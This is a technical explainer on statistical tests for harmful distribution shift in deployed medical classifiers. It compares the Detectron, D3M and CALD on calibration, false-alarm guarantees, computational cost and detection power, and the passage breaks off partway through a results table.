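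Splitting a small batch reduces power here, as it does in the classifier two-sample test. If the true disagreement rate is 50%, a rate measured on five patients has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and more old patients would not reduce this noise. Ginsberg adds that five training patients may be too few to produce a g that disagrees with f on other patients like them.

### Calibration runs

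The Detectron uses the same batch of ten patients to train g and to measure how often it disagrees with f. Ginsberg argues that if training is brief, g should still disagree with f on more of a shifted batch than of an unshifted one.

The price is that the contradictions are no longer independent trials. They all come from classifiers fitted to those very patients. Even if P = Q, g will contradict f more often on its own training batch than on unseen old patients, so Fisher's test would raise false alarms far too often. No formula gives the distribution of the disagreement rate either, because it depends on every detail of the training. Ginsberg and colleagues estimate it by experiment:

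1. Divide the labelled data from P into a training set, a validation set and a held-out pool, and train f without the pool.
2. Draw a random batch from the pool, of the same size as the new batch. Train up to five classifiers in sequence to contradict f on it, and record the disagreement rate.
3. Start again from f with another random batch and another random seed, until there are 100 recorded rates.
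4. Take the 95th percentile of these rates as the threshold.
5. Run the same procedure once on the new batch, and raise an alarm if its disagreement rate is above the threshold.

The calibration runs include the same memorisation as the run on the new batch, so memorisation no longer biases the comparison. It can still make the test useless, because if g disagrees with f on the whole batch in every calibration run, the threshold is 100% and no new batch can exceed it.

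Everything that affects the disagreement rate must be the same in both kinds of run, including the batch size, which also determines the weight λ. The calibration batches must also contain only cases that f did not train on. The documentation for Ginsberg and colleagues' code loosely describes these batches as samples from the training set, but their algorithm draws them from the held-out pool. If an operator reused training cases, g would have to match the correct labels and contradict f on the same patients, which would probably make the calibration rates, and therefore the threshold, too low.

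In small batches, the disagreement rate can take only a few values, which changes the real false-alarm rate. Here is an invented example. An operator performs 100 calibration runs on batches of ten patients:

| Disagreement rate | Number of calibration runs |
|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 93 |
| 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

The threshold is 0.4, the 95th smallest of the 100 calibration results. To exceed it, the new batch needs at least five contradictions out of ten. Only two of the calibration runs had that many, so the estimated false-alarm rate is 2% instead of the intended 5%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7%.

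D3M, the monitoring method that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a percentile of disagreement rates on unshifted batches as its threshold, but it raises an alarm when the new rate equals the threshold as well as when it exceeds it. In the example, four contradictions would then trigger an alarm, and the estimated false-alarm rate would be 7%. Nguyen and colleagues state that the new rate should be above the threshold with probability α when nothing has changed, which does not account for ties.

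An operator can avoid the question by calculating a p-value directly. The operator counts the calibration runs with a rate at least as high as the new one, adds 1, and divides by the number of calibration runs plus 1. In the example, a new rate of 0.4 gives (7 + 1)/101, or 7.9%, and a rate of 0.5 gives (2 + 1)/101, or 3.0%. Only the second is significant at the 5% level.

### The entropy variant

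The disagreement rate ignores changes in g's probabilities that don't change its prediction. Suppose f gives a patient a 90% chance of survival, and training lowers g's estimate from 90% to 60%. Both still predict survival, so the case doesn't count as a disagreement, even though g's estimate has fallen most of the way to the 50% cutoff.

Ginsberg and colleagues' second version of the test measures such movements. For each case, the operator averages the class probabilities of f and of all the classifiers trained against it, then computes the entropy of the average,

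−Σ p̂_c log p̂_c, summing over the classes c.

Entropy is zero when the average puts all its probability on one class and highest when it gives every class the same probability. With a single g, the patient above has an average survival probability of 75% and an entropy of 0.56. If g had stayed at 90%, the entropy would be 0.33. If g had fallen to 20%, reversing the predicted class, the average would be 55% and the entropy 0.69.

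A batch of 50 now yields 50 entropies instead of a single rate. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares them with the entropies from the calibration runs and gives a p-value. The operator can't rely on this p-value directly, because the test assumes that the 50 entropies are independent, yet they all come from the same few classifiers. If those classifiers happen to be unusually uncertain, all 50 entropies rise together, and the p-value may be tiny even when P = Q.

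The second calibration corrects for this. The operator compares the entropies of each calibration run with the pooled entropies of the other 99. This produces 100 p-values for batches that have not shifted, and their 5th percentile becomes the new threshold. The operator compares the new batch with 99 randomly chosen calibration runs, so that the pool has the same size as before, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below the threshold. For instance, if 5% of unshifted batches have p-values below 0.001, the new batch's p-value must also be below 0.001 to raise an alarm. The second calibration needs no more training because it reuses the classifiers from the 100 calibration runs.

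Entropies vary almost continuously, so ties are much less of a problem than with disagreement rates. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures differences in both directions, so unusually low entropy can also raise an alarm, whereas the disagreement test responds only to increases in disagreement.

### What the significance level guarantees

Every calibration batch comes from P, so the procedure shows how the statistic behaves under the null hypothesis that P = Q. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the inputs have shifted, but it does not establish that the shift is harmful, though Marchant and colleagues, for example, describe a significant Detectron result as flagging the shift as harmful.

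Ginsberg states a broader null hypothesis, under which Q is not a harmful shift and the average disagreement rate on Q is no higher than on P. The calibration does not control false alarms under that hypothesis. Suppose unshifted batches always give disagreement rates between 0.2 and 0.4, with an average of 0.3. After a harmless shift, half the batches give 0.1 and half give 0.5. The average is still 0.3, so the broader null hypothesis is true, but the test raises an alarm half the time.

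For P = Q itself, there is a guarantee that holds with a finite number of calibration runs. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove it for CALD, a related test that briefly retrains part of a model and measures how well it still fits old labelled cases. With K calibration runs,

false-alarm rate ≤ α + 1/(K + 1).

At the 5% level, the limit is 7.0% for the 50 runs in their main experiments and 6.0% for the Detectron's 100.

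The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the results would not change their joint probability. If P = Q and the operator treats the new batch exactly like the others, the run on it is the 101st run of the same procedure, so its result is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. If the threshold is the 95th smallest calibration result, the new result triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top six, which has a probability of 6/101, or 5.9%. Using the 96th smallest instead leaves five places and brings the probability just below 5%. As long as an alarm requires a result strictly above the threshold, ties can only lower these probabilities.

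This argument holds whatever the statistic measures, so it also applies to the Detectron if the same conditions hold. Nguyen and colleagues list three for CALD: the old data and all training settings stay fixed across runs, the batches are independent draws from the same distribution, and training is deterministic, so the same batch always gives the same result. The Detectron's training is random, but the argument still holds if every run, including the one on the new batch, uses a fresh random seed.

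The requirement of independent batches is harder to meet. A hundred separate batches of 50 patients need 5,000 held-out records. If the hospital has only 200, two calibration batches will share 12 or 13 patients on average, and all 100 batches will reflect whatever is unusual about those 200 patients. D3M has the same problem because it draws its calibration batches with replacement from one held-out set.

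Real batches may not be independent draws either. Patients who arrive in the same week may be affected by the same influenza outbreak or heatwave, while a random calibration batch mixes patients from every season. A week's admissions can then look unusual even if the mix of patients over the year has not changed. Calibrating on complete past weeks would make the comparison fairer, but the hospital would need nearly two years of held-out records for 100 batches.

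The requirement that settings be fixed rules out some common forms of tuning. In their main experiments, the CALD researchers chose the learning rate for each data set using both unshifted data and known shifted data, and they acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this. When they used one fixed learning rate instead, false-alarm rates without a shift stayed close to the bound and average detection performance was similar. Someone using Detectron would break the same requirement by looking at the result on the new batch, then training for longer and testing again. Running both the disagreement and entropy versions and reporting whichever is significant can also nearly double the false-alarm rate.

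Even when every condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. An operator performs one set and keeps its threshold, which may by chance be too low or too high. With 100 runs and a statistic without ties, the true false-alarm rate will be between about 2.6% and 10% in nine cases out of ten. A thousand runs would narrow the range to roughly 4% to 6%.

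If P and Q differ, even harmlessly, the new run is not exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the bound no longer holds. The CALD paper points out that no absolute limit on false alarms is possible in this case.

### Testing every week

The significance level applies to a single test, but a hospital would want to monitor its model continuously. D3M, for example, is meant to check batches periodically. If nothing ever changes and the hospital performs 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

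1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

On average, there would be 2.6 false alarms over the year. Even the 2% rate in the invented example would give a 65% chance of at least one. The hospital would probably reuse one set of calibration runs, so the weekly results would not be completely independent, but this hardly lowers the chance of a false alarm during the year, which is still 92% with 100 calibration runs and no ties.

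The hospital could use a stricter threshold and raise an alarm only when a weekly result exceeds every calibration result. If nothing has changed, the largest of the K calibration results and 52 weekly results is equally likely to come from any of the runs. The chance of a false alarm during the year is therefore 52/(K + 52), which is 34% for 100 calibration runs. Reducing it to 5% requires 988 runs. With batches of ten patients, this rule may also never be able to raise an alarm, because no weekly result can exceed the threshold if g contradicts f on all ten patients in even one of the 988 runs.

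A less demanding option is to require alarms in two consecutive weeks. If the weekly tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, the probability of false alarms in both weeks of a given pair is 0.25%. A year contains 51 such pairs, so the chance that this rule raises a false alarm during the year is below 13%. The rule delays every true alarm by at least a week, half of the 14 days the hospital would otherwise wait for its patients' outcomes.

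## What does the test cost, and can the retraining be avoided?

Calibrating the Detectron takes far more work than testing one batch with it. Each of the 100 calibration runs trains up to five classifiers, so the operator trains up to 500 before deployment and then up to five more for each new batch. A hospital that tests once a week would take nearly two years to train as many classifiers as it did during calibration. The stricter rule that needs 988 calibration runs would require up to 4,940 classifiers.

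The threshold is valid for only one batch size and one version of f. If 43 patients arrive one week and 57 the next, the hospital must either calibrate for both batch sizes or always test the same number of patients, such as the latest 40. It must also recalibrate whenever it retrains f. But calibration uses only old data, so the hospital can finish it before deploying f.

### How much training the Detectron needs

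The compute needed to train one disagreeing classifier depends on the model. Ginsberg and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier f with 200 passes through the training images, and each disagreeing classifier with at most ten. Calibration can therefore take up to 5,000 passes, 25 times as many as training f. Testing each new batch can take up to 50 passes, a quarter as many as training f.

On Camelyon17, f needed only five passes through the 302,436 training images. To save time, the researchers trained each disagreeing classifier on a random 50,000 of these images per pass. Testing one batch can still involve processing up to 2.5 million images, compared with 1.5 million for training f. These figures are upper limits because the validation check can stop training early.

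Training is much faster on tables of patient data. The boosted trees that Ginsberg and colleagues used for heart disease each took less than five seconds to train. At that speed, training 500 classifiers takes less than 42 minutes, and testing a new batch takes less than 25 seconds.

Neural networks may also need far less training than these limits allow. In a study of running time, Ginsberg and colleagues used batches of 100 images and gave each disagreeing classifier a single training step on the whole batch and 412 random training images. They removed the contradicted images after each step, as usual, and continued for up to 150 steps. The gap between the average disagreement rates on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10 was widest after about 50 steps. But after only ten steps, the disagreement rate separated shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of nearly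 1.

Ten steps process 5,120 images, so 100 calibration runs of this length would take about 5% of the work of training f. This result comes from one data set, and a batch of ten images would give a weaker signal than a batch of 100. The researchers could also tell that ten steps were enough because they knew which images had shifted, but an operator with only unshifted data would have to rely on the 50% disagreement rule of thumb.

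Most of the ordinary two-sample tests are cheaper:

| Test | Work before deployment | Work for each new batch | Old data needed for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | f processes a held-out sample once | f processes the batch once | Stored outputs of f |
| Classifier two-sample test | None | One trained classifier | Unlabelled inputs |
| H-divergence with autoencoders | Three autoencoders in each of 100 calibration runs | Three autoencoders | Unlabelled inputs |
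| Detectron | Up to 500 trained classifiers | Up to five trained classifiers | Labelled training and validation data |

Black box shift detection needs almost no computation beyond running f, which has to process the new cases anyway to make its predictions. Ginsberg and colleagues consider the Detectron about as computationally demanding as H-divergence and the deep-kernel test, and they argue that the computation is justified where a failing model could do serious harm.

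The need for training data may be a greater obstacle than computing time. Every g has to keep fitting the training data, so the operator needs that data whenever a new batch arrives. A hospital that bought its classifier from a company may never have had it. Nguyen and colleagues add that privacy rules may forbid keeping identifiable patient records indefinitely, and that a small bedside device may lack the space to store them.

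### D3M replaces training with sampling

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) needs neither retraining nor the training data once f is in use. Nguyen and colleagues explain on their project page that finding the classifier that contradicts f most is hard. They instead draw many candidates at random and keep the one that contradicts f most.

To make this possible, D3M gives f a variational Bayesian last layer, which James Harrison, John Willes and Jasper Snoek introduced in 2024. An ordinary neural network turns an input into a list of features, and its last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. A variational Bayesian last layer treats its weights as uncertain, so each logit has a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the input. f averages the softmax probabilities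 over these distributions and predicts the class with the highest average.

For each training case, with input x and correct label y, training maximises

average of log softmax(z)_y − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here z is the list of logits, q(z | x) is their distribution for input x, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards high probabilities for the correct label. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and discourages the layer from becoming more certain than the data justify.

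The test then has four steps:

1. Draw a batch at random from held-out, unshifted cases, of the same size as the batches to be tested.
2. For each case, draw 5,000 sets of logits from its distribution. Divide each set by a number τ, called the temperature, apply the softmax, and draw a label at random from the resulting probabilities. This gives 5,000 complete labellings of the batch. Compute the share of cases on which each labelling contradicts f, and keep the largest share.
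3. Repeat this for 1,000 batches, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results for a 5% test.
4. Apply step 2 to the new batch, and raise an alarm if the result reaches the threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues draw labels at random because the sampled logits vary too little. Only the last layer is uncertain, so the class with the highest sampled logit is usually the one f already predicts. Random labels produce more contradictions, and a temperature above 1 further increases their number by flattening the probabilities.

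Testing a new batch takes one pass through the network, followed by arithmetic on random numbers. Nguyen and colleagues report that all the work before deployment took less than five minutes for the heart disease data, less than ten for CIFAR-10, and less than an hour each for Camelyon17 and the hospital records. They used graphics processors for the image data, with at least 80 gigabytes of memory for Camelyon17. They give no time for testing a deployed batch, and they did not time the Detectron on the same machines.

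D3M can monitor only a model with this kind of last layer, so it cannot monitor boosted trees. The operator of an existing neural network can freeze most of it and train only a new last layer, as Nguyen and colleagues did with a pretrained network on Camelyon17. The new layer then makes the predictions, so the operator has to check f's accuracy again.

### The cost of tuning D3M

D3M is sensitive to its settings, which include the temperature and the strength of the second term in the training formula. Poor settings make it raise an alarm on every batch, shifted or not. For each batch size, Nguyen and colleagues therefore searched for settings that gave few false alarms and detected as many harmful shifts as possible. They acknowledge that this search moves the computation to before deployment. They prefer this because a hospital can run the search on a large computer and then monitor f on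 a small one.

The search for settings can be slow. If one trial on Camelyon17 takes an hour, trying 50 combinations takes about two days. The search also requires examples of harmful shift, since the researchers chose settings partly by how well the test detected one. A hospital that doesn't know how its patients will change has no such examples, and settings that suit an influx of older patients may not suit a change in laboratory equipment.

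Even with good settings, some monitors raised too many false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues checked each finished monitor on fresh unshifted data, counted only those with a false-alarm rate below 10%, and kept starting new runs until ten had passed. An operator can make the same check and discard a monitor that fails, but this takes more computation and another set of held-out cases.

### Is D3M still looking for a contradicting classifier?

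D3M's formulas draw the logits and the label separately for each patient, which has a simple consequence. Let c(x) be f's confidence, the probability that it gives to its own prediction on input x. With a temperature of 1, a random label for x contradicts f with probability 1 − c(x). For a batch of m cases, the expected disagreement rate of a single labelling is therefore

(1/m) · Σ [1 − c(x)], summing over the batch.

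This is f's average uncertainty about the batch. The same formula holds at other temperatures, with the probabilities each temperature produces. Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 on every data set except Camelyon17, where they used 2.

The largest rate among 5,000 labellings is higher than this average, but with a temperature of 1 it too depends only on f's confidence in each prediction and on chance. Here is what happens with 50 patients:

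| f's confidence | Average contradictions per labelling | Typical largest number in 5,000 labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every patient | 5 | 14 |
| 80% for every patient | 10 | 21 |
| 50% for ten patients, 100% for the rest | 5 | 10 |

The first and last rows have the same average uncertainty but different maxima. If f's predictions are slightly uncertain for every patient, contradictions can occur by chance anywhere in the batch, but if they are uncertain for only ten patients, there can be at most ten contradictions. D3M's result therefore depends on both how uncertain the predictions are and how widely that uncertainty is spread.

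These labellings need not come from any classifier. If two patients have identical records, a classifier must give them the same label, but D3M may draw survival for one and death for the other. In the earlier drug example, no interval could contradict f at both 33 mg and 40 mg, but a random labelling easily can. To sample a classifier, the operator would draw one set of last-layer weights, apply it to the whole batch, and take the highest logit for each case.

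D3M thus resembles black box shift detection more than its description suggests, since both look for changes in f's own outputs. It keeps part of the original idea in the last layer, whose weights stay uncertain where the training data do not determine them. This uncertainty lowers f's confidence on inputs that depend on those weights. But f's confidence should also be lower when the outcome is a matter of chance. If 40% of patients with a certain record die, f's confidence that such a patient will survive should be only 60%, even if every good classifier makes the same prediction.

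Responding to this second kind of uncertainty can be useful. If f's probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right in about 60% of the cases where it is 60% confident, its average uncertainty equals its error rate. D3M is weaker when f is confident and wrong, because it will rarely draw a label that differs from f's. The Detectron can still train a rival that contradicts f in such cases.

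Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may produce classifiers that are not accurate enough on the old data. Their theoretical guarantees apply to an ideal version of D3M that does search among accurate classifiers. They did not compare D3M with the plain average of f's uncertainty, which an operator could compute without drawing labels. That comparison would show whether taking the largest of 5,000 rates adds anything.

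### Generating whole classifiers

Another way to avoid repeated training is to generate complete classifiers. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, train one neural network to produce the weights of others. They use flow matching, a method better known for generating images. It starts from random numbers x and moves them according to

dx/dt = v(x, t),

where the generator has learned the velocity v from examples. Here x is a list of weights, and the examples come from networks that the researchers have already trained. They also use weights saved during training, so that the generator can imitate the path that gradient descent takes. A further method steers the generator towards weights that earn a high reward.

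Saragih and colleagues give efficiency as a main reason for this approach, because a trained generator can produce a classifier in a single inference pass. They apply it to harmful covariate shift and report that it outperforms the closest comparable baseline. Better detection does not by itself reduce the computation the test needs, which includes training the example networks and then the generator. Training a generator only to imitate good classifiers also does not push it to produce ones that contradict f on this week's patients, so it needs some steering for each batch.

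The saving therefore depends on how many classifiers one generator can supply and how much steering each batch requires. Saragih and colleagues expect the method to be most practical for large numbers of small networks. The Detectron's 500 calibration classifiers could fit that description if f is small. The boosted trees in the heart disease experiment take only seconds to train, so the method would save little time there.

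### CALD monitors a model that nobody trained on the hospital's data

Both the Detectron and D3M assume that f learned from the operator's own training data. A prior-fitted network, by contrast, is trained once by its developers on millions of synthetic data sets. In each data set, they show it some labelled cases, called the support set, and train it to predict the labels of the others. A hospital can then enter its past patients' records as the support set, together with the records of new patients, and receive predictions immediately, without changing the network's weights.

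In effect, the network learns to approximate

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ,

where D is the support set and θ stands for a rule that could have generated the data. The formula averages the predictions of all such rules, giving more weight to those that better explain D. TabPFN and TabICL are two networks of this kind for tables of data.

For a prior-fitted network, the Detectron would have to train g by the same algorithm as f, which means repeating the training on millions of synthetic data sets. Nguyen and colleagues write in the CALD paper that retraining such a network can also make it less accurate. D3M needs its Bayesian last layer, and Nguyen and colleagues state on their project page that D3M does not work for models that learn from examples in their input.

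CALD, short for Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement, changes only the decoder, the small part of the network that turns features into logits. For two classes, the layer sizes in the paper imply about 75,000 decoder weights in TabPFN and 530,000 in TabICL. The operator sets aside some labelled old patients, called the anchor set, who are not in the support set. The operator then records the network's predictions for the new batch and trains the decoder with the loss

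average ordinary loss on the anchor set + β · average disagreement cross-entropy on the new batch.

Nguyen and colleagues set β to 1 in CALD, which gives the batch as much weight as the whole anchor set, whereas the Detectron gives the batch less weight than a single training case. Learning to contradict the original predictions can therefore easily spoil CALD's fit to the anchor patients. CALD measures this damage by the loss on the anchor set after 50 training steps and does not use the number of contradictions.

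If the batch comes from P, contradicting the predictions should interfere with fitting the anchor set, so the anchor loss should stay high. If the batch has shifted, the decoder should be able to do both, so the loss should be lower. The operator therefore raises an alarm when the anchor loss falls below the 5th percentile of the calibration results.

In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 128 cases and 50 calibration runs. Each new batch takes 50 training steps, so calibration takes 2,500. Each step of their algorithm passes the support set, anchor set and batch through the network. But only the decoder changes, so an implementation could in principle compute the features once and reuse them, which would leave very little work for each step.

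CALD still needs old labelled data for every test. This is less of a burden than for the Detectron, because a prior-fitted network already needs its support set to make predictions. The only labelled data CALD adds is the anchor set.

### Why a shift should lower the anchor loss

The argument for CALD rests on the directions in which the two parts of the loss push the decoder. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss, the direction in weight space that increases it fastest, and let g_e be the gradient of the disagreement loss. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η(g_a + g_e). To a first approximation, the anchor loss then changes by

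−η · (‖g_a‖² + ⟨g_a, g_e⟩).

The inner product ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ is negative when the two gradients oppose each other and zero when they are perpendicular. Suppose ‖g_a‖² is 4. If the inner product is zero, each step lowers the anchor loss by 4η. If it is −3, each step lowers the loss by only η. If it is below −4, the loss rises.

To see what determines the inner product, Nguyen and colleagues analyse a decoder with a single layer. The inner product is then an average over all pairs of one anchor patient and one new patient. Each pair contributes

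(inner product of their error vectors) × (inner product of their feature vectors).

An error vector is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the probabilities that the loss favours. For example, if the network gives an 80% risk of death to an anchor patient who died, that patient's error vector is (0.2, −0.2), with the classes in the order survival, death. If the network gives a new patient a 90% risk, the new patient's error vector is (−0.9, 0.9), because the disagreement loss favours survival for that patient. The inner product of the two vectors is −0.36. If the patients have similar features, the pair contributes a negative amount, and training cannot easily raise the predicted risk for one while lowering it for the other.

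If the anchor patient survived instead, and the network had predicted survival with 80% probability, the inner product of the error vectors would be +0.36. But survivors and patients with a high predicted risk should have features that point in opposite directions once the analyst subtracts the average, so the product of the error and feature inner products is negative again. On unshifted data, both kinds of pair therefore tend to slow the fall in the anchor loss.

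If the new patients' features are nearly perpendicular to those of the anchor patients, every product is close to zero and the interference nearly disappears. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the network is less certain about shifted cases, which makes the disagreement gradient smaller. With two classes, this can explain only part of the effect, because the length of the new patient's error vector only halves as the network's confidence falls from 100% to 50%. Most of the change has to come from the features.

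### The limits of CALD's theorem

Nguyen and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. With T training steps,

expected anchor loss without a shift − expected anchor loss with a shift ≥ Tη(γ − εB) − O(T²η²).

Here γ measures the interference on unshifted data, and B combines several constants. ε is an upper limit on how closely the features of any new case align with those of any anchor case, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. The last term is an error that becomes negligible when the steps are small enough. The theorem guarantees a lower anchor loss under shift only if ε is below γ/B.

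This condition is hard to meet because ε has to cover every pair. A single new patient who closely resembles an anchor patient can bring ε close to 1. The researchers argue that ε approaches zero as P and Q stop overlapping, so the theorem covers only very large shifts, which ordinary two-sample tests also find easily. When they estimated the constants on ten benchmark data sets, the condition failed on all of them.

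They therefore tested the mechanism directly by recording the alignment of the two gradients and the change in the anchor loss at every step on six data sets. With shifted batches, the loss fell faster on all six when the gradients were more closely aligned. With unshifted batches, this held on four, and on the other two the gradients stayed so strongly opposed that their alignment varied little. This mainly confirms that the first-order formula is accurate enough for steps of this size, and doesn't show that shifted and unshifted batches differ.

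Nguyen and colleagues made a second measurement that does bear on that difference. Using TabPFN with one fixed learning rate, they averaged each gradient over the training steps and computed the inner product of the averages. The inner product was higher for shifted than for unshifted batches on nine of the ten data sets, as the argument predicts. This gap was weakest or reversed on CIFAR-10 and the heart disease data, where the anchor loss also hardly distinguished shifted from unshifted batches. These results are reasonable evidence that the proposed mechanism operates at shifts too small for the theorem to cover, but they give an operator no assurance about a new data set.

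## How many unlabelled cases does it need, compared with ordinary two-sample tests?

Ginsberg and colleagues argue that the Detectron's power on small batches justifies its extra computation. In 2022 they compared it with six other methods on three shifts, using batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases. One of the Detectron's two versions had the highest power in all nine settings, but its lead over the best of the other methods ranged from 2 to 55 percentage points.

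### The 2022 comparison

All three shifts make f less accurate. Its accuracy is ten percentage points lower on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10. On Camelyon17, f classifies lymph-node images by whether they contain metastatic cancer. It was trained on images from three hospitals and classified 93% of those hospitals' images correctly, but only 81% of the images from another hospital, where different equipment produces images with higher contrast.

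On the heart disease data, f predicts the diagnosis from nine features, including age, cholesterol and chest pain type. The researchers measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that f gives a sick patient a higher risk than a healthy one. For boosted trees, this fell from 0.88 in Cleveland and Hungary to 0.70 in Switzerland and Long Beach. For a small neural network, it fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

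Besides the four two-sample tests, the comparison included deep ensembles. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained in the same way as f but with different random seeds. The test averages their predictions for each case and compares the entropies of these averages between old and new cases. Because the networks are not trained to disagree, this test is a useful check on whether training for disagreement adds anything.

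For each dataset and batch size, Ginsberg and colleagues drew 100 random batches of shifted cases and counted the alarms at the 5% level. The table gives the power in percent for 10, 20 and 50 cases, in that order:

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 7, 5, 12 | 16, 38, 87 | 13, 22, 46 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3, 4, 4 | 11, 59, 59 | 15, 51, 98 |
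| Deep-kernel maximum mean discrepancy | 24, 10, 5 | 42, 62, 69 | 9, 12, 27 |
| H-divergence | 2, 5, 4 | 3, 7, 23 | 15, 26, 37 |
| Deep ensemble (entropy) | 33, 52, 68 | 14, 26, 82 | 13, 32, 64 |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 | 24, 57, 82 |
| Detectron (entropy) | 35, 56, 92 | 97, 100, 100 | 45, 88, 100 |

The sixth competing method, relative Mahalanobis distance, compares how far a case's features lie from each class with how far they lie from the data as a whole. It performed similarly to black box shift detection, but better on the heart disease data with 20 or 50 patients.

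The Detectron's advantage is clearest on Camelyon17, where it detected the shift in 97% of trials with only 10 images. On CIFAR-10.1, it detected the shift in only 37% of trials with 10 images. Its 4-point lead over the deep ensemble at 10 and 20 images is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 7 points, and it is clearly ahead only at 50 images. The classifier two-sample test and H-divergence flagged 2% to 5% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, no more than they should when nothing has changed.

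Ginsberg and colleagues recommend the entropy version for its power, which was the highest or within 2 points of the highest in every setting. They consider the disagreement rate easier to interpret because it tracks the share of cases that f gets wrong. But on heart disease with 50 patients, the disagreement version detected the shift in 82% of trials, compared with 98% for the classifier two-sample test.

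When patients arrive slowly, it can be better to wait for a larger batch. On the heart disease data, one entropy test on 20 patients has a power of 88%. A test on ten patients has a power of 45%, so two independent tests of that size would detect the shift with a probability of 1 − 0.55², or 70%, and would have nearly twice the chance of a false alarm.

The other tests need more patients, but not always many more. On the heart disease data, the classifier two-sample test matched the Detectron at 40 patients, and the deep ensemble, black box shift detection and relative Mahalanobis distance matched it at 100. A hospital that admits 50 patients a week takes two weeks to reach 100, and by then the first 14-day outcomes are arriving. A hospital that admits 50 a day would save only a day by using the Detectron.

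### Why the Detectron does well with few cases

Two differences could explain the Detectron's power. It trains on the whole batch, while the classifier two-sample test has to split it. The Detectron also starts from f, which was trained on thousands of labelled cases and has already learned which features matter for the prediction. A new classifier trained only to tell old cases from new ones has to find a relevant difference among all the irrelevant ones.

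The results suggest that neither using f nor training on the whole batch is enough alone. H-divergence trains on the whole batch but doesn't use f, and it was among the weakest tests. In this comparison, the classifier two-sample test for images started from f's weights but had to split the batch, and it had no power on CIFAR-10.1. Black box shift detection uses f and the whole batch but doesn't train on the new cases, and its power was 16% with ten Camelyon17 images.

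Training for disagreement mattered more on Camelyon17 than on CIFAR-10.1. The deep ensemble did nearly as well as the Detectron on small batches from CIFAR-10.1, but its power was only 14% with ten images from Camelyon17. This may be because the CIFAR-10.1 images look like the old ones but are harder to classify, so networks that differ only in their random seeds disagree about them without being trained to. The images from the new Camelyon17 hospital share a higher contrast, which g can use to reverse f's predictions on them without affecting the old images. The ensemble's networks never train on the new images, so their training doesn't push them to use that contrast.

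A more direct test of this explanation would compare the Detectron with an old-versus-new classifier that also trains on the whole batch. The classifier could do this if the operator set its threshold from calibration runs, as is done for the Detectron. Ginsberg and colleagues did not include such a classifier, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from training for disagreement and how much from not splitting the batch.

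### What else differed between the tests

On heart disease, the Detectron and the classifier two-sample test used boosted trees, while the other methods used a neural network. Ginsberg and colleagues note that the two models performed similarly on the old patients, but the network did much worse on the new ones. Black box shift detection was therefore monitoring a model with a larger loss of performance. The fairest comparison on this dataset is between the two tests that used trees. The Detectron's entropy version led the classifier test by 30 points with 10 patients, 37 with 20 and 2 with 50.

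The heart disease data are also scarce. Only about 120 old patients were available for calibration, so two calibration batches of 50 would share about 21 patients. Overlapping batches vary less than fresh ones, which can make the threshold too low. If the test statistic behaved like a simple average and the researchers drew each batch without replacement, a nominal 5% test would raise false alarms on about 6% of fresh unshifted batches of ten, 8% of batches of 20 and 14% of batches of 50. This may partly explain the Detectron's perfect score at 50 patients, but probably not its lead at ten.

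Some rival tests were also run on smaller samples than they had been validated on. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that earlier studies had validated the deep-kernel test and H-divergence only on samples of at least 200. They consulted the developers of H-divergence and tried training its autoencoders on old data first, but its power on small batches stayed low. On CIFAR-10.1, the deep-kernel test's power fell from 24% to 5% as the batch grew. A working test should gain power with more data, so the 24% at ten images may not reflect the shift at all.

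The standard errors in the 2022 comparison are at most 5 percentage points, but they include only the variation between batches, not the variation from using another f or another set of calibration runs. A threshold that happens to be too low raises the measured power on all 100 test batches.

### Projection Norm

An operator could try to estimate f's error on the new cases instead of testing for a shift. Projection Norm, which Yaodong Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a new network on the new inputs with f's predictions as labels. It then measures how far this network's weights are from those of a network trained on old data. A larger distance predicts a higher error.

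Ginsberg and colleagues turned this distance into a test by comparing it with the distances for unshifted batches. They ran it on CIFAR-10.1 at the 5% level:

| Images in the batch | Projection Norm | Detectron (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 17% | 56% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 48% | Not reported |
| 200 | 76% | Not reported |
| 500 | 99% | Not reported |

Projection Norm had less power with 100 images than the Detectron had with 20, and it needed between 200 and 500 images to match the Detectron's result with 50. Ginsberg and colleagues say it also takes at least as much computation as the Detectron. Still, with 50 images it did better than any of the four two-sample tests, which suggests that using f's predictions helps on this subtle shift even without training for disagreement.

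### D3M's power and its spread

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three datasets in 2025. They trained ten monitors for each setting and tried each on 100 shifted batches. The figures below are the average power in percent and its standard deviation across monitors:

| Cases in the batch | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 ± 10 | 89 ± 20 | 38 ± 19 |
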